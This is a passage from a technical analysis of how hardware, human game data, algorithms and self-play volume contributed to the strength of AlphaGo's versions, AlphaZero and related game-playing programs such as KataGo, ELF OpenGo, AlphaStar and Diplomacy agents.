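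The remaining change was from 176 GPUs to 48 TPUs. At 54 points per doubling, gaining 595 points from hardware alone would take about 2,000 times as much hardware. At 176 points per doubling, the steepest rate on the curve beyond eight GPUs, it would still take about ten times as much. For that tenfold increase, each TPU would have had to do the work of about 37 of the older GPUs, or 65 after accounting for the wider networks. Hardware is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, although it could explain a substantial part.

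The gain from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee came from a combination of better self-play games, larger networks, longer training and faster chips. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because both programs started from human games and DeepMind did not publish how much human data AlphaGo Lee used.

### From AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master

AlphaGo Master introduced the learning algorithm and single residual network that DeepMind later used for AlphaGo Zero. Like earlier versions, it started training from weights learned from human games and used handcrafted input features and rollouts.

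The hardware used during play cannot explain this gain, because Master used 4 TPUs and AlphaGo Lee used 48. In the 2016 study, the program lost little strength when it went from 64 GPUs to 8, but a great deal when it went from 8 to 1. If Master also lost strength from having fewer chips, its other changes added more than the 1,119 points in the table.

Search speeds give a rough measure of this handicap. According to Okun, AlphaGo Lee examined 100,000 positions per second. AlphaGo Zero ran about 4,000 simulations per second in its training games. If Master searched at a similar speed to Zero, it ran about 1/25 as many simulations per second as AlphaGo Lee and still played far better. Okun also reports that Master used a tenth of AlphaGo Lee's computation and ran on a single TPU. The AlphaGo Zero paper gives four TPUs, which fits the figure of a tenth better, since AlphaGo Lee used 48.

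The two accounts also differ on Master's training data. Okun reports that Master learned entirely from games that earlier versions had played against themselves, while Silver and colleagues write that its training started with supervised learning on human games. Their paper is the stronger source because they developed Master and describe the method in detail. The accounts may be partly compatible, if Master's starting weights came from training on human games and all its later training data came from self-play. Even on Okun's account, human games would have influenced Master indirectly, because the earlier versions had learned from them.

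Neither human data nor the hardware used during games therefore explains the improvement from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master well. The remaining explanations are the new algorithm and architecture, and the amount of self-play, but their effects cannot be separated using public information. Because the new method searches before every training move, AlphaGo Zero's three-day run needed about 250 times as many network evaluations as the 2016 pipeline, and Master's training may have needed a similar number or many more.

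The three-day version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, which sets a lower limit of about 600 Elo points on its lead. A lead of that size corresponds to a 97% chance of winning each game, and a program with a lower chance would win 100 games in a row less than 5% of the time. AlphaGo Zero reached this strength with only 4.9 million self-play games and no human games, and it used a twelfth as many TPUs as AlphaGo Lee during the match. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, whereas AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. These times do not show that the new method needed less computation, because the shorter run may have used many more chips.

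DeepMind's test of four network architectures cannot be used to split the 1,119 points further, because its ratings come from a different tournament with different opponents. In that test, the new architecture added about 1,200 points on a fixed set of games. Subtracting this from 1,119 would leave a negative contribution for the new learning algorithm.

### From AlphaGo Master to AlphaGo Zero

Unlike AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero did not start from weights trained on human games, and it used no handcrafted features or rollouts. Both programs played on a single machine with four TPUs, so this comparison controls for hardware better than comparisons between other versions.

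The match between the two programs confirms the rating difference, even though each side had two hours in the match and only five seconds per move in the tournament. A lead of 327 points predicts about 87 wins in 100 games, and Zero won 89. That score corresponds to a lead of 363 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 256 to 470.

The cause of the gain is less certain. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run used 29 million games and 40 residual blocks, twice as many blocks as the three-day run. If Master had a smaller network or a shorter run, that difference alone could account for the 327-point gain. DeepMind also retuned the search settings for the 40-day run, using the network from the three-day run.

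The only clue to how long Master trained is a footnote in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, according to which Master and Zero both trained for 100 times "this length of time". The footnote follows a sentence about the 8 hours AlphaZero needed to overtake AlphaGo Lee, and 100 times 8 hours is 33 days, close to Zero's known 40 days. Using AlphaZero's full training time of 34 hours instead would give 142 days, much too long for Zero. Master therefore probably trained for about a month, although 100 is a round number and the footnote doesn't cover the number of games, the chips or the size of the network.

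The 2016 experiments suggest that the features and rollouts were once valuable. In games played with search, a policy network that received only the stones and the recency of each move won 34% of games against one with the full set of features. That is a loss of about 115 Elo points, and removing the rollouts lowered the rating by 713. If these parts had kept their value, removing them should have weakened AlphaGo Zero. The most likely explanation is that the newer network could learn much of the same information, so the old parts added little. A larger network or a longer run may also have hidden a remaining loss.

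AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can exceed Master's strength without human games, handcrafted features or rollouts, but not that removing them made the program stronger. Testing that would require a second run of Master with the same network, number of games and search as Zero. DeepMind's supervised control doesn't provide this comparison because it learned from human games alone.

### AlphaZero and the three-day AlphaGo Zero

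AlphaZero came after AlphaGo Zero, but DeepMind played it only against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, so the match does not extend the series of ratings beyond 5,185.

AlphaZero used a simpler algorithm than AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero had used the symmetry of the Go board to turn each position into eight training examples and to rotate or reflect positions at random during search. AlphaZero did neither, because chess and shogi lack this symmetry. It also dropped the test that a new network had to pass before it could generate games, and always used the latest weights. It used almost the same settings for all three games instead of tuning the search for each.

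| | AlphaGo Zero (three days) | AlphaZero, 2017 run | AlphaZero, 2018 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 21 million | – |
| Simulations per move | 1,600 | 800 | – |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Positions per step | 2,048 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Training time | 3 days | 34 hours | 13 days |
| TPUs for self-play | Not published | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| AlphaZero's score in the match | – | 60% | 61% |

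In the 2017 run, AlphaZero played 4.3 times as many self-play games as AlphaGo Zero but used half as many simulations per move. If the games were equally long, it used about 2.1 times as much search in total. It also trained on twice as many positions. AlphaZero then beat AlphaGo Zero 60 games to 40, with each program given four TPUs and one minute per move. The score corresponds to a lead of 70 Elo points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 140.

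This small advantage combines at least two opposing effects. AlphaZero trained on more games but lost the extra examples that AlphaGo Zero got by rotating and reflecting each game. If each of these versions counts as a separate game, AlphaGo Zero had about 39 million games to AlphaZero's 21 million. But the eight versions contain the same moves and result, so they add less information than eight new games would. The match cannot show how much each effect contributed, or whether dropping the network test helped or hurt.

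A longer run gave almost the same result. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported 13 days of training for Go and a score of 61% against AlphaGo Zero. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) adds that both programs played the match on the same hardware, with four first-generation TPUs and 44 CPU cores. The self-play chips ran for about 170,000 TPU-hours in the 2017 run and 1.56 million in the 2018 run, a ninefold increase that coincided with a change of one percentage point in the score.

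These results do not show that more self-play had stopped helping, because the 2018 match was played under different conditions (three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move) and chip time does not measure how many games the system played. The 2018 run learned more per training step, overtaking AlphaGo Lee after 74,000 steps, compared with 165,000 in 2017. However, it took 30 hours to do so instead of 8. The system may have generated more new games per step, which would explain both differences.

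Silver and colleagues conclude that a general method can recover the performance of one that uses symmetry to multiply its data by eight. The match supports this, although AlphaZero needed more self-play. It doesn't show that AlphaZero's algorithm learns more from each game, and the 2017 run suggests that it learns less.

### Public readings of AlphaGo's progress

DeepMind's announcement of the new program in October 2017, titled *AlphaGo Zero* (a different text from the essay of that name), lists the simpler inputs, the single network and the absence of rollouts as improvements. It credits "the algorithmic change" with making the system much more powerful and efficient. According to the caption of a power consumption chart, AlphaGo became more efficient through hardware gains at first and algorithmic advances later.

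The comparison of versions largely supports the caption. From Fan to Lee, the design power of the hardware fell by about three-quarters as TPUs replaced GPUs. From Lee to Master, the type of chip stayed the same, but the number of chips fell by a factor of 12 and the rating rose by 1,119 points. DeepMind's emphasis on the algorithm also fits the change from Lee to Master, if "algorithm" includes the new network. However, without knowing how much computation was used to train Master, we can't rule out that the old methods would have gained a good deal from the same amount.

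The announcement is less convincing where it attributes AlphaGo Zero's strength to freedom from the limits of human knowledge, because Master started from human games and was already much stronger than AlphaGo Lee. Zero is rated 1,446 Elo points above Lee, but only 327 of those points (23%) separate it from Master, and even those may have come from a larger network or a longer run.

In 2016, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage offered an explanation that stressed hardware and effort. AlphaGo Fan was then the only version DeepMind had described in a paper, and for that version the ratings give his explanation considerable support. It was rated 1,211 points above Crazy Stone (1,929) on 176 GPUs, but only 252 points above it on one GPU. By this count, the additional GPUs accounted for 959 points, or 79% of the lead.

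How much credit each change gets depends on the order in which the changes are made. Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs with no GPUs, and it lacked the large neural networks that made GPUs so useful to AlphaGo. Giving Crazy Stone the same hardware before changing its algorithm would probably have added much less than 959 points, so the algorithm would have received more of the credit. Brundage's emphasis on hardware also fits Master poorly if it refers to the hardware used in play, but it fits better if it includes training, where the new method used far more computation. The role of effort is harder to test because effort raises strength only through better algorithms, data or hardware, so it cannot be a separate item in the comparison.

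In 2017, AlphaGo Zero also became evidence in a long-running dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson over whether AI would advance in sudden jumps from a few general insights or gradually, through many separate tools. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as support for sudden jumps, since a simple system had quickly overtaken the accumulated human knowledge of Go. Hanson replied that success at one narrow task is weak evidence of how many tools a general intelligence would need.

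The record supports Yudkowsky's point about simplicity, since Zero had fewer parts than any earlier version and the highest rating. His point about speed is weaker, because the three days of training depended on a very large number of chips working in parallel. The jump to Zero also looks smaller when Master is included, because Master already had most of the gain over AlphaGo Lee while still using human games and handcrafted features.

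Hanson's objection concerns tasks other than Go, so ratings of Go programs cannot settle it. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented about two months after AlphaGo Zero, provides some evidence that the method is not limited to Go, since the same algorithm learned chess and shogi with almost no changes. But Go, chess and shogi are all board games in which both players see the whole position, and the program received the exact rules in advance.

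## Tests of human training data

The most direct test of human data would be to run the same self-play training twice, once from random weights and once from a network already trained on human games. DeepMind published no such pair of runs for Go. AlphaGo Master started from human games and used AlphaGo Zero's method, but DeepMind released too little about Master's training for a fair comparison. DeepMind did publish a control experiment that trained a network only on human games, without self-play.

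### AlphaGo Zero's supervised control

As a control, Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero's 20-block network for three days on human games from the KGS server. It predicted 60.4% of the human moves in held-out games, more than any earlier network. The human-trained network at first played better than AlphaGo Zero, which had started from random moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. According to Dominik Klein's *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), AlphaGo Zero eventually led by more than 500 Elo points.

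The two players shared a network design, so the lead must come from the training data and targets, which differed in several ways at once. If AlphaGo Zero produced games at a steady rate, it had played about 1.6 million after 24 hours, ten times the 160,000 games in the KGS set. The KGS players were strong amateurs (6 to 9 dan), and 35.4% of their games were handicap games. A human game record also shows only the move the player chose, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search gave the network a probability for every move. The control shows that this self-play run produced a stronger player than this set of human games did, but not how much of the lead came from better players, more games or more informative targets.

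Silver and colleagues also tested the networks on professional games that none of them had trained on:

| | Trained on KGS games, 20 blocks | Self-play, 20 blocks, 3 days | Self-play, 40 blocks, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

AlphaGo Zero was worse at predicting professionals' moves, which is unsurprising because it often preferred other moves. The second row is harder to interpret because the paper's main text says the human-trained network was better at predicting the winners of professional games, but its table shows a smaller error for the self-taught networks. *Neural Networks for Chess* also reports that the self-taught network made better predictions. If the table is right, AlphaGo Zero judged human positions better than a network trained on human games.

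DeepMind did not vary the number of human games, but more games from similar players would probably have raised the control network's accuracy on new games by less than 1.6 percentage points. The network predicted 62.0% of moves in the games it trained on and 60.4% in new ones. As a training set grows, accuracy on new games usually rises and accuracy on the training games falls, until the two nearly meet. A larger network, or games by stronger players, could have changed this limit.

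### Move prediction and playing strength

Even a 1.6-point difference in accuracy could matter, because Silver and colleagues found in the 2016 paper that small improvements in accuracy led to large improvements in strength. They trained policy networks of three widths on the same KGS positions and had each play AlphaGo's standard policy network without search. The narrowest, with 128 filters per layer, predicted 54.6% of moves and won 36% of its games. The widest, with 256 filters, predicted 55.9% and won 67%. The 1.3-point difference in accuracy therefore corresponded to a difference of about 223 Elo points.

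This ratio does not carry over to other ways of raising accuracy. Averaging the widest network's output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board raised its accuracy from 55.9% to 57.0%, but its score rose only from 67% to 69%, or about 16 Elo points. A network with only 12 of the 48 input planes predicted 54.7% of moves, about as many as the narrow network, but won only 30% of its games. With four planes, accuracy dropped to 47.6%, but the score fell only to 25%. Accuracy measures how closely a network matches the human players it learned from on average, so it can rise on moves that barely affect the result or fall slightly on the few that decide it. The Elo gain from additional human games therefore cannot be calculated from move prediction alone.

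AlphaGo's imitation network guided the search better than the policy-gradient network did, although it was much weaker without search. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because humans spread their choices over several good moves. The search formula makes that explanation plausible.

Suppose the network's most probable move has an average value of 0.1, a better move is untried and has a provisional value of 0, and the exploration constant c is 1. If the network gives the two moves probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and other moves are ignored, the search first tries the better move after 8 visits to the most probable one. If a more confident network gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.005, this takes about 730 visits. The second network may play better without search because it rarely picks a poor move, but with search, its confidence delays the discovery of good moves to which it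 gives low probabilities.

This advantage of human data depended on the 2016 learning rule, which pushed the network towards a single best move. AlphaGo Zero's network learns from visit counts, which give some probability to the alternatives that the search explored at length. This training target can therefore produce a varied policy without human games.

### One result per game

AlphaGo's first value network was trained to judge positions from human games on the KGS server, but it memorised the games' results. The set contained 29.4 million positions but only 160,000 games, so about 184 positions shared each result. The same set provides about 184 times as many separate answers for predicting moves, because each position has its own.

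When DeepMind switched to training its value network on one position from each of 30 million self-play games, the number of positions rose by only 2%, but the number of game results rose nearly 190-fold and the overfitting almost disappeared. The number of independent games mattered more than the number of positions.

The comparison also changed the players, though, so it does not isolate the effect of using independent positions. Policy networks produced the new games, and their play may be easier to predict than human play. A cleaner experiment would take 184 positions from each of 160,000 self-play games and check whether the overfitting returned.

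AlphaGo Zero's supervised control also shows that overfitting can be reduced without new games. On the KGS games, its value error was 0.177 in training and 0.185 in testing. Silver and colleagues attribute this small gap to the network's combined policy and value outputs and to the low weight of 0.01 on the value error. Most of the training signal came from the moves, so the shared layers were less able to memorise results. The two papers may measure error on different scales, since the later one divides squared errors by four in its charts and the earlier one doesn't mention doing so. The ratio of test error to training error is unaffected by such scaling. It was 1.95 for the first value network (0.37 against 0.19), 1.04 with separate self-play games (0.234 against 0.226) and 1.05 for the control. By this measure, the change of algorithm removed nearly as much overfitting as 30 million new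 games did.

### Varying the number of games

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) varied the number of human chess games used for training. They trained Transformers of several sizes to play without search, using positions from 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million games on the website Lichess. At every network size, training on more games led to more solved chess puzzles. Networks with 7 million parameters or more began to overfit with 10,000 games but not with 100,000. The benefit of a larger network therefore depended on the number of training games.

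Ruoss and colleagues trained networks to predict the scores that Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines, gave to the legal moves in each position. The positions came from human games, but the networks did not learn to imitate the players' moves. The main experiment used 10 million games, which yielded 530 million distinct positions and 15.3 billion move scores. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level.

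The model trained on human positions with engine scores was also stronger than AlphaZero's networks without search. In a tournament among programs, it was rated 2,299, against 1,992 for AlphaZero's value network and 1,777 for its policy network. AlphaZero had learned from 44 million self-play games, but its network had only 27.6 million parameters. The value network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that also learns by self-play, was rated higher, at 2,418 without search. Human positions with engine scores can therefore produce a strong player, but the programs also differ in size, inputs and training, so the comparison does not show which source of data is better.

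Ruoss and colleagues' experiments with a single small network of 9 million parameters are easier to interpret. In one, they kept the games and scores the same and changed only how often each position came up in training. The network solved 83.3% of the puzzles when every distinct position was equally likely, and 49.9% when common positions came up as often as in real games. They suspect that the greater variety of positions explains the difference. Many human games repeat the same openings, so a count of games overstates how much a network can learn from them. Part of the gap may reflect the tests, since puzzles and the filtered test positions contain few common openings.

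A chess experiment also bears on the AlphaGo Zero control. The team trained three networks on the same number of examples, about 40 million. One learned to predict Stockfish's score for a move, one its score for a position, and one only its best move. In games against each other, the first two were about equally strong, with ratings 252 and 264 points above the third, even though the third learned from a player far stronger than any human. DeepMind's human-trained network also learned from single moves, so the form of the target could account for a substantial part of AlphaGo Zero's lead over it. The size of this effect in Go is unknown, and AlphaGo Zero learned move probabilities, not a score for each move.

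Improving the teacher made less difference. Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish between 0.05 and 0.5 seconds for each evaluation, and the small network solved between 83.3% and 85.4% of the puzzles, with no steady trend. At this network size, giving Stockfish ten times as long did not improve the network's score.

### Human games as a head start

Programs trained without self-play can also surpass the humans whose games they learned from. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) introduced CrazyAra, which plays a form of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Its network trained for a day and a half on 569,537 human games. Combined with search, it beat Justin Tan, the 2017 world champion, by four games to one. Tan's rating was more than 400 points above that of the average player in the training set, so an average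 player would have scored about 9% against him. Five games are a small sample, but the result is evidence that imitation does not limit a program to the level of the games it learned from. Search can correct the network's choices, and a network that learns from thousands of players need not repeat any one player's mistakes.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crazyhouse*, Czech (2019) then started self-play from a network trained on human games. Three V100 GPUs generated one million games in 18 days. The resulting program scored 61 wins, 3 draws and 36 losses against a version of Stockfish for chess variants, a lead of about 89 Elo points with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 160. *Supervised and Reinforcement Learning from Observations in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2022) describes a program for a form of chess where players cannot see most of the opponent's pieces. It also learned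 first from recorded games, which were public. Its approximate rating on a public leaderboard was 1,118 after this supervised training and 1,330 after reinforcement learning, and it had not clearly stopped improving.

Both projects measure how much reinforcement learning improves a network first trained on recorded games. Measuring how much that initial training on human games helps self-play requires a second run from random weights with the same budget. *Neural Networks for Chess* still listed the benefit of starting from human games as an open question for chess in 2022.

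The AlphaGo Zero control gives a rough estimate of how much training time human games could save in Go. AlphaGo Zero overtook the human-trained player within 24 hours, so starting at that player's strength would have saved at most one day of the three-day run if learning then continued at the usual pace. Learning might instead have been faster if human games led self-play towards better positions, or slower if they kept it close to human habits for longer.

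One day was a small saving for DeepMind, but it corresponds to about a third of the run's 1.57 trillion network evaluations, which would take the consumer graphics card in the earlier example nearly a century. The same human games can therefore be indispensable to a student with three chips even if they are of almost no use to a laboratory with thousands. This fits Czech's choice to start from human games, since his stated aim was to make progress with less data and hardware.

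A program can also avoid a slow start without human games. Wang, Preuss and Plaat (2020), in *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements*, started with an untrained network but changed the search in the first phase of self-play. Because the network's early value estimates are meaningless, the program supplemented them with rollouts, or with statistics that share a move's results across branches of the search tree. Most of these additions improved on the baseline in three small board games. In games of that size, a better early search can provide some of the benefit of starting from human games. Random rollouts carry less information in Go, so the result may not transfer.

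### Exploration in StarCraft II

A self-play program can learn only from its own games. In Go, even random players finish their games, and one of them wins, so the first games already contain useful information. Learning this way is harder in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time without seeing most of the map. A player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and the benefit of an early decision may appear only thousands of steps later.

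If a successful plan requires 20 particular decisions and an untrained player makes each of them one time in ten, it will complete the plan on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. More self-play helps little at such odds. Human games give the program examples of complete plans, which it can then improve through self-play.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained DeepMind's AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 human games, which made it better than 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning against a group of other AlphaStar agents then brought it above 99.8% of them.

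Human games also steered AlphaStar's exploration throughout the second stage of training. Agents received a penalty for moving too far from the imitation network's policy and rewards for following build orders (the sequences in which players construct their first buildings and units) from sampled human games. In the ablations, the version without any human data was by far the weakest, and Vinyals and colleagues call human data critical to good performance.

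The ablation shows how much human data contributed given AlphaStar's method and amount of training. It does not prove that an agent cannot learn StarCraft II without such data. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, learned by self-play without human game records. Its designers used a very large amount of compute and added rewards for intermediate achievements such as earning gold. These rewards also encode human knowledge, but this report's definitions treat them as part of the algorithm.

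### Cooperation in Diplomacy

Self-play has a problem in Diplomacy that better exploration cannot solve. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, give their orders simultaneously, and need one another's support to make progress. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk and must infer each other's intentions from their moves.

Go is a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, an optimal strategy guarantees a minimum average result against every opponent. A program that learns near-optimal play by playing itself will therefore also do well against humans, even if it has never seen a human game. There is no such guarantee in a game with seven players who can cooperate.

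Driving, for example, works if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right. Drivers who learned only from one another could settle on either rule, and they would crash on a road where people follow the other one. More practice among themselves would only strengthen the habit.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested self-play without human data in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. Their agent, DORA, reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game. An agent they trained from scratch for the full seven-player game learned a strategy that was incompatible with that of agents whose training had started from human games. Self-play succeeded in the two-player version despite its enormous number of possible orders, so the difficulty in the full game seems to come largely from having to fit in with the other players, although seven players also make learning harder in other ways.

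In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), the same group kept self-play but tied it to human behaviour. They trained one policy, τ, to imitate human players. The agent then maximised its expected score minus a penalty for departing from τ. For fixed behaviour by the other players, the best policy has the form

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

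where Q(a) is the expected score of an action and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose humans support a neighbour with probability 0.30 and make a surprise attack with probability 0.01, and the expected scores are 0.40 and 0.50. If these are the only two options under consideration, an agent with λ = 0.1 attacks about 8% of the time. With λ = 0.02, it attacks about 83% of the time. A large λ produces an agent that behaves like a human, and a small one produces an agent that pursues its own estimate of the score.

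During training, the penalty also applies to the simulated opponents, so the agent learns to respond to players who are competent but still play like humans. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. They ranked first and third in an Elo model that also included players with two or fewer games. The exact ranks are uncertain because there were so few games per participant.

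## Self-play volume: games, search per move and reuse of positions

A learning curve that plots a program's strength against the number of self-play games cannot show how much of the gain comes from the games. The number of network updates rises with the number of games, and the size of each update, or even the network itself, may change during training.

### AlphaGo Zero's two runs

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random weights:

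| | First run | Second run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 days | 40 days | 13 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million | 5.9 |
| Batches of 2,048 positions | 700,000 | 3.1 million | 4.4 |
| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 | 2 |

In both runs, the ratings of successive networks, measured at 0.4 seconds per move, climbed steeply at first and then flattened. The first run showed none of the oscillation or forgetting that earlier work on self-play had suggested. In sample games from that run, the program chased captures like a human beginner after 3 hours (0.2 million games), showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive after 19 hours (1.3 million), and handled several battles at once after 70 hours (4.8 million). It passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours (2.5 million), with half of the run's games still to play before the 100–0 win. These game counts are approximate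 and assume a steady rate of play.

The size of the second run's gain is uncertain because DeepMind published no match between the two finished programs. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, and the three-day program was at least about 600 points stronger, so its rating was roughly 4,340 or higher. The 40-day program was rated 5,185, at most about 850 points above the three-day program. This limit is rough because the 600-point lead comes from a match with two hours per player, while the ratings come from games with five seconds per move.

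Besides playing more games, the second run used a 40-block network, which needs about twice as much computation per evaluation. Together, these changes meant that self-play used about 12 times as much compute. DeepMind also retuned the search and added a transposition table, which lets a search reuse its work when different move orders lead to the same position.

Separating the effect of more games from that of a larger network would take two more runs, one with 20 blocks and 29 million games and one with 40 blocks and 4.9 million. The two factors probably interact. If the 20-block network had almost stopped improving after 4.9 million games, another 24 million would have improved it little, but the larger network might have needed them.

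AlphaZero also had 20 blocks and played 21 million games, yet it beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero only 60–40. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* lists 31 wins in 50 games with White and 29 in 50 with Black. A 20-block network may therefore have had little left to gain from more games, in which case much of the second run's improvement came from the larger network. This evidence is weak because AlphaZero also searched less on each move.

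### Games played and positions learned

The number of games a program plays and the number of updates it makes can vary independently, because it can train on the same games more or less often. In its first run, AlphaGo Zero made 700,000 updates using 2,048 positions each, for a total of 1.43 billion draws. Assuming 200 moves per game, its 4.9 million games contained 980 million positions, so it used each one about 1.5 times on average. Because it drew positions at random, it never used about 23% of them. The average would be 1.2 uses at 250 moves per game and 1.6 at 184.

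The imitation network of the 2016 AlphaGo reused its data far more. It trained for 340 million steps of 16 positions each, or 5.44 billion draws from 28.4 million human positions. Each position was therefore drawn about 192 times, or about 24 times in each of its eight rotations and reflections. The network made almost four times as many draws as AlphaGo Zero did in three days, but from about 1/35 as many positions, so self-play's contribution was new positions to learn from.

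Two open-source projects widen the comparison. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a 19-day run of KataGo on at most 28 GPUs. The table assumes 200 moves per game for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo, but the last column does not depend on that assumption.

| Training run | Games | Positions available | Draws | Draws per position | Draws per game |
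|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, imitation network | 160,000 | 28 million | 5.4 billion | 192 | about 35,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million | 980 million | 1.4 billion | 1.5 | 293 |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | 29 million | 5.8 billion | 6.3 billion | 1.1 | 219 |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 21 million | 4.2 billion | 2.9 billion | 0.7 | 137 |
| ELF OpenGo | 20 million | 4.0 billion | 3.1 billion | 0.8 | 154 |
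| KataGo, 2019 | 4.2 million | 241 million | 954 million | 4.0 | 227 |

The number of training samples drawn from each game matters for the value output, because all positions from a game share one result. KataGo used each recorded position four times, more than any other self-play program in the table. But it recorded only about 57 positions per game, partly because it skipped moves that it had searched only briefly. As a result, training used each game's result less often than in AlphaGo Zero's first run.

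Too much reuse of positions harms training. Tian and colleagues report that ELF OpenGo learned worse when it played far fewer than ten games per training batch, probably because the network overfitted. At ten games per batch, training sampled each game about 205 times. AlphaGo Zero's first run, however, trained successfully with seven games per batch, perhaps because it rotated and reflected positions. One reason ELF OpenGo used only one training machine was that more machines would have produced updates faster than self-play could supply games for them.

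Doubling the number of games while keeping the number of updates fixed therefore measures the value of fresher data. If the updates double too, the result also includes the effect of longer training.

### The training window and the win test

AlphaGo Zero trained on its most recent 500,000 games. This window covered 10% of the first run, or about seven hours of play, and less than 2% of the second. A longer window offers more variety and reduces overfitting, but it keeps games by older, weaker networks. Silver and colleagues divide self-play into iterations of 25,000 games, so the window held the last 20 iterations, and the first run lasted 196.

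Wu let KataGo's window grow during the run from 250,000 positions to about 22 million, or 9% of all the positions recorded by the end. A small early window helps because the first games are nearly random and soon lose their value, but it can't be too small. ELF OpenGo waited for a minimum number of games before it started training because it otherwise tended to overfit the first few.

The win test determined which network produced the games. While AlphaGo Zero played one iteration of games, training produced between three and four candidate networks on average. Each candidate had to score more than 55% over 400 games against the current network, which corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points. A candidate as strong as the current network would pass by luck about 2% of the time, and one 20 Elo points stronger would pass only 18% of the time. The test therefore protected the quality of the games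 but delayed the use of many small improvements.

KataGo's test was more lenient. A candidate needed only 100 wins in 200 games, which an equally strong network achieves about half the time, so the test mainly rejected candidates that were clearly weaker. AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo had no test.

Tian and colleagues trained a small network with each procedure for 12 hours, and the one trained in AlphaZero's way beat the one trained in AlphaGo Zero's way 100–0. They attribute the advantage to AlphaZero's procedure producing more than five times as many games on the same hardware. In ELF OpenGo's version of the older procedure, the machines threw away unfinished games whenever a new network took over, and they spent time waiting for one another. The result therefore does not show that the win test makes networks learn worse from a given set of games, and a comparison with equal numbers of games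 could have ended much closer. The change of procedure is algorithmic, but it seems to have worked largely by increasing self-play volume.

### Many quick games or fewer deep searches

With a fixed amount of compute, a program can play more games only by searching less on each move. One billion network evaluations is enough for 3,125 games of 200 moves at 1,600 simulations per move, or for 50,000 games of the same length at 100 simulations per move.

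The value output benefits from the larger number of games, even if they are not especially well played. The first AlphaGo's value network, for example, learned from games played without search.

The policy output needs deeper searches. When all moves look equally good, the search formula distributes visits roughly in proportion to the network's own probabilities. A move with a probability of 0.5% gets an average of half a visit in a search of 100 simulations and eight visits in one of 1,600. In the short search, the program often never tries the move, and the resulting target repeats the network's existing estimates. Wu cites informal tests by another Go programmer in which the best number of simulations for policy learning was close to AlphaZero's 800.

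Wu trained versions of KataGo for about two days each with fixed limits of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600 simulations per move. None did as well as a version using playout cap randomization, which searches deeply on some moves and briefly on the rest. In an informal trial, the 600-simulation version produced so few games that it overfitted badly, so Wu doubled its training window. He suspects that some overfitting remained, because the version's strength jumped when he later switched to a larger network. The benefit of a larger network can therefore look unusually large when searches are deep and games are few.

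### ELF OpenGo and the learning rate

ELF OpenGo's main run used a 20-block network, 1,600 simulations per move and 2,000 GPUs for self-play. In 16 days, the system played about 20 million games and trained on 1.5 million batches. Tian and colleagues measured its progress against a prototype that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The new network matched the prototype after about 1 million batches, or 13 million games.

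How far it then pulled ahead is less clear. By the end of the run it won 60% of its games against the prototype, which corresponds to 70 Elo points, and Facebook AI (2019) gives the same percentage. Tian and colleagues also estimate that their final model led by about 150 points. They chose this model from an earlier point in the run, after 1.29 million batches, based on matches between models. Strength varied widely from one network to the next throughout the run, so an especially good network could be much stronger than the run's average.

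These fluctuations matter for any estimate of what more games add, and the usual way of rating networks can hide them. If each network is rated on games against the previous one, the rating rises whenever the new network wins, even if it has become worse against older versions. ELF OpenGo became weaker between 300,000 and 400,000 batches by a measure that compares each network with a mixture of all the others, but the rating from successive pairs did not show the decline. That rating was also higher when Tian and colleagues compared networks every 25,000 batches instead of every 50,000, although the networks were the same.

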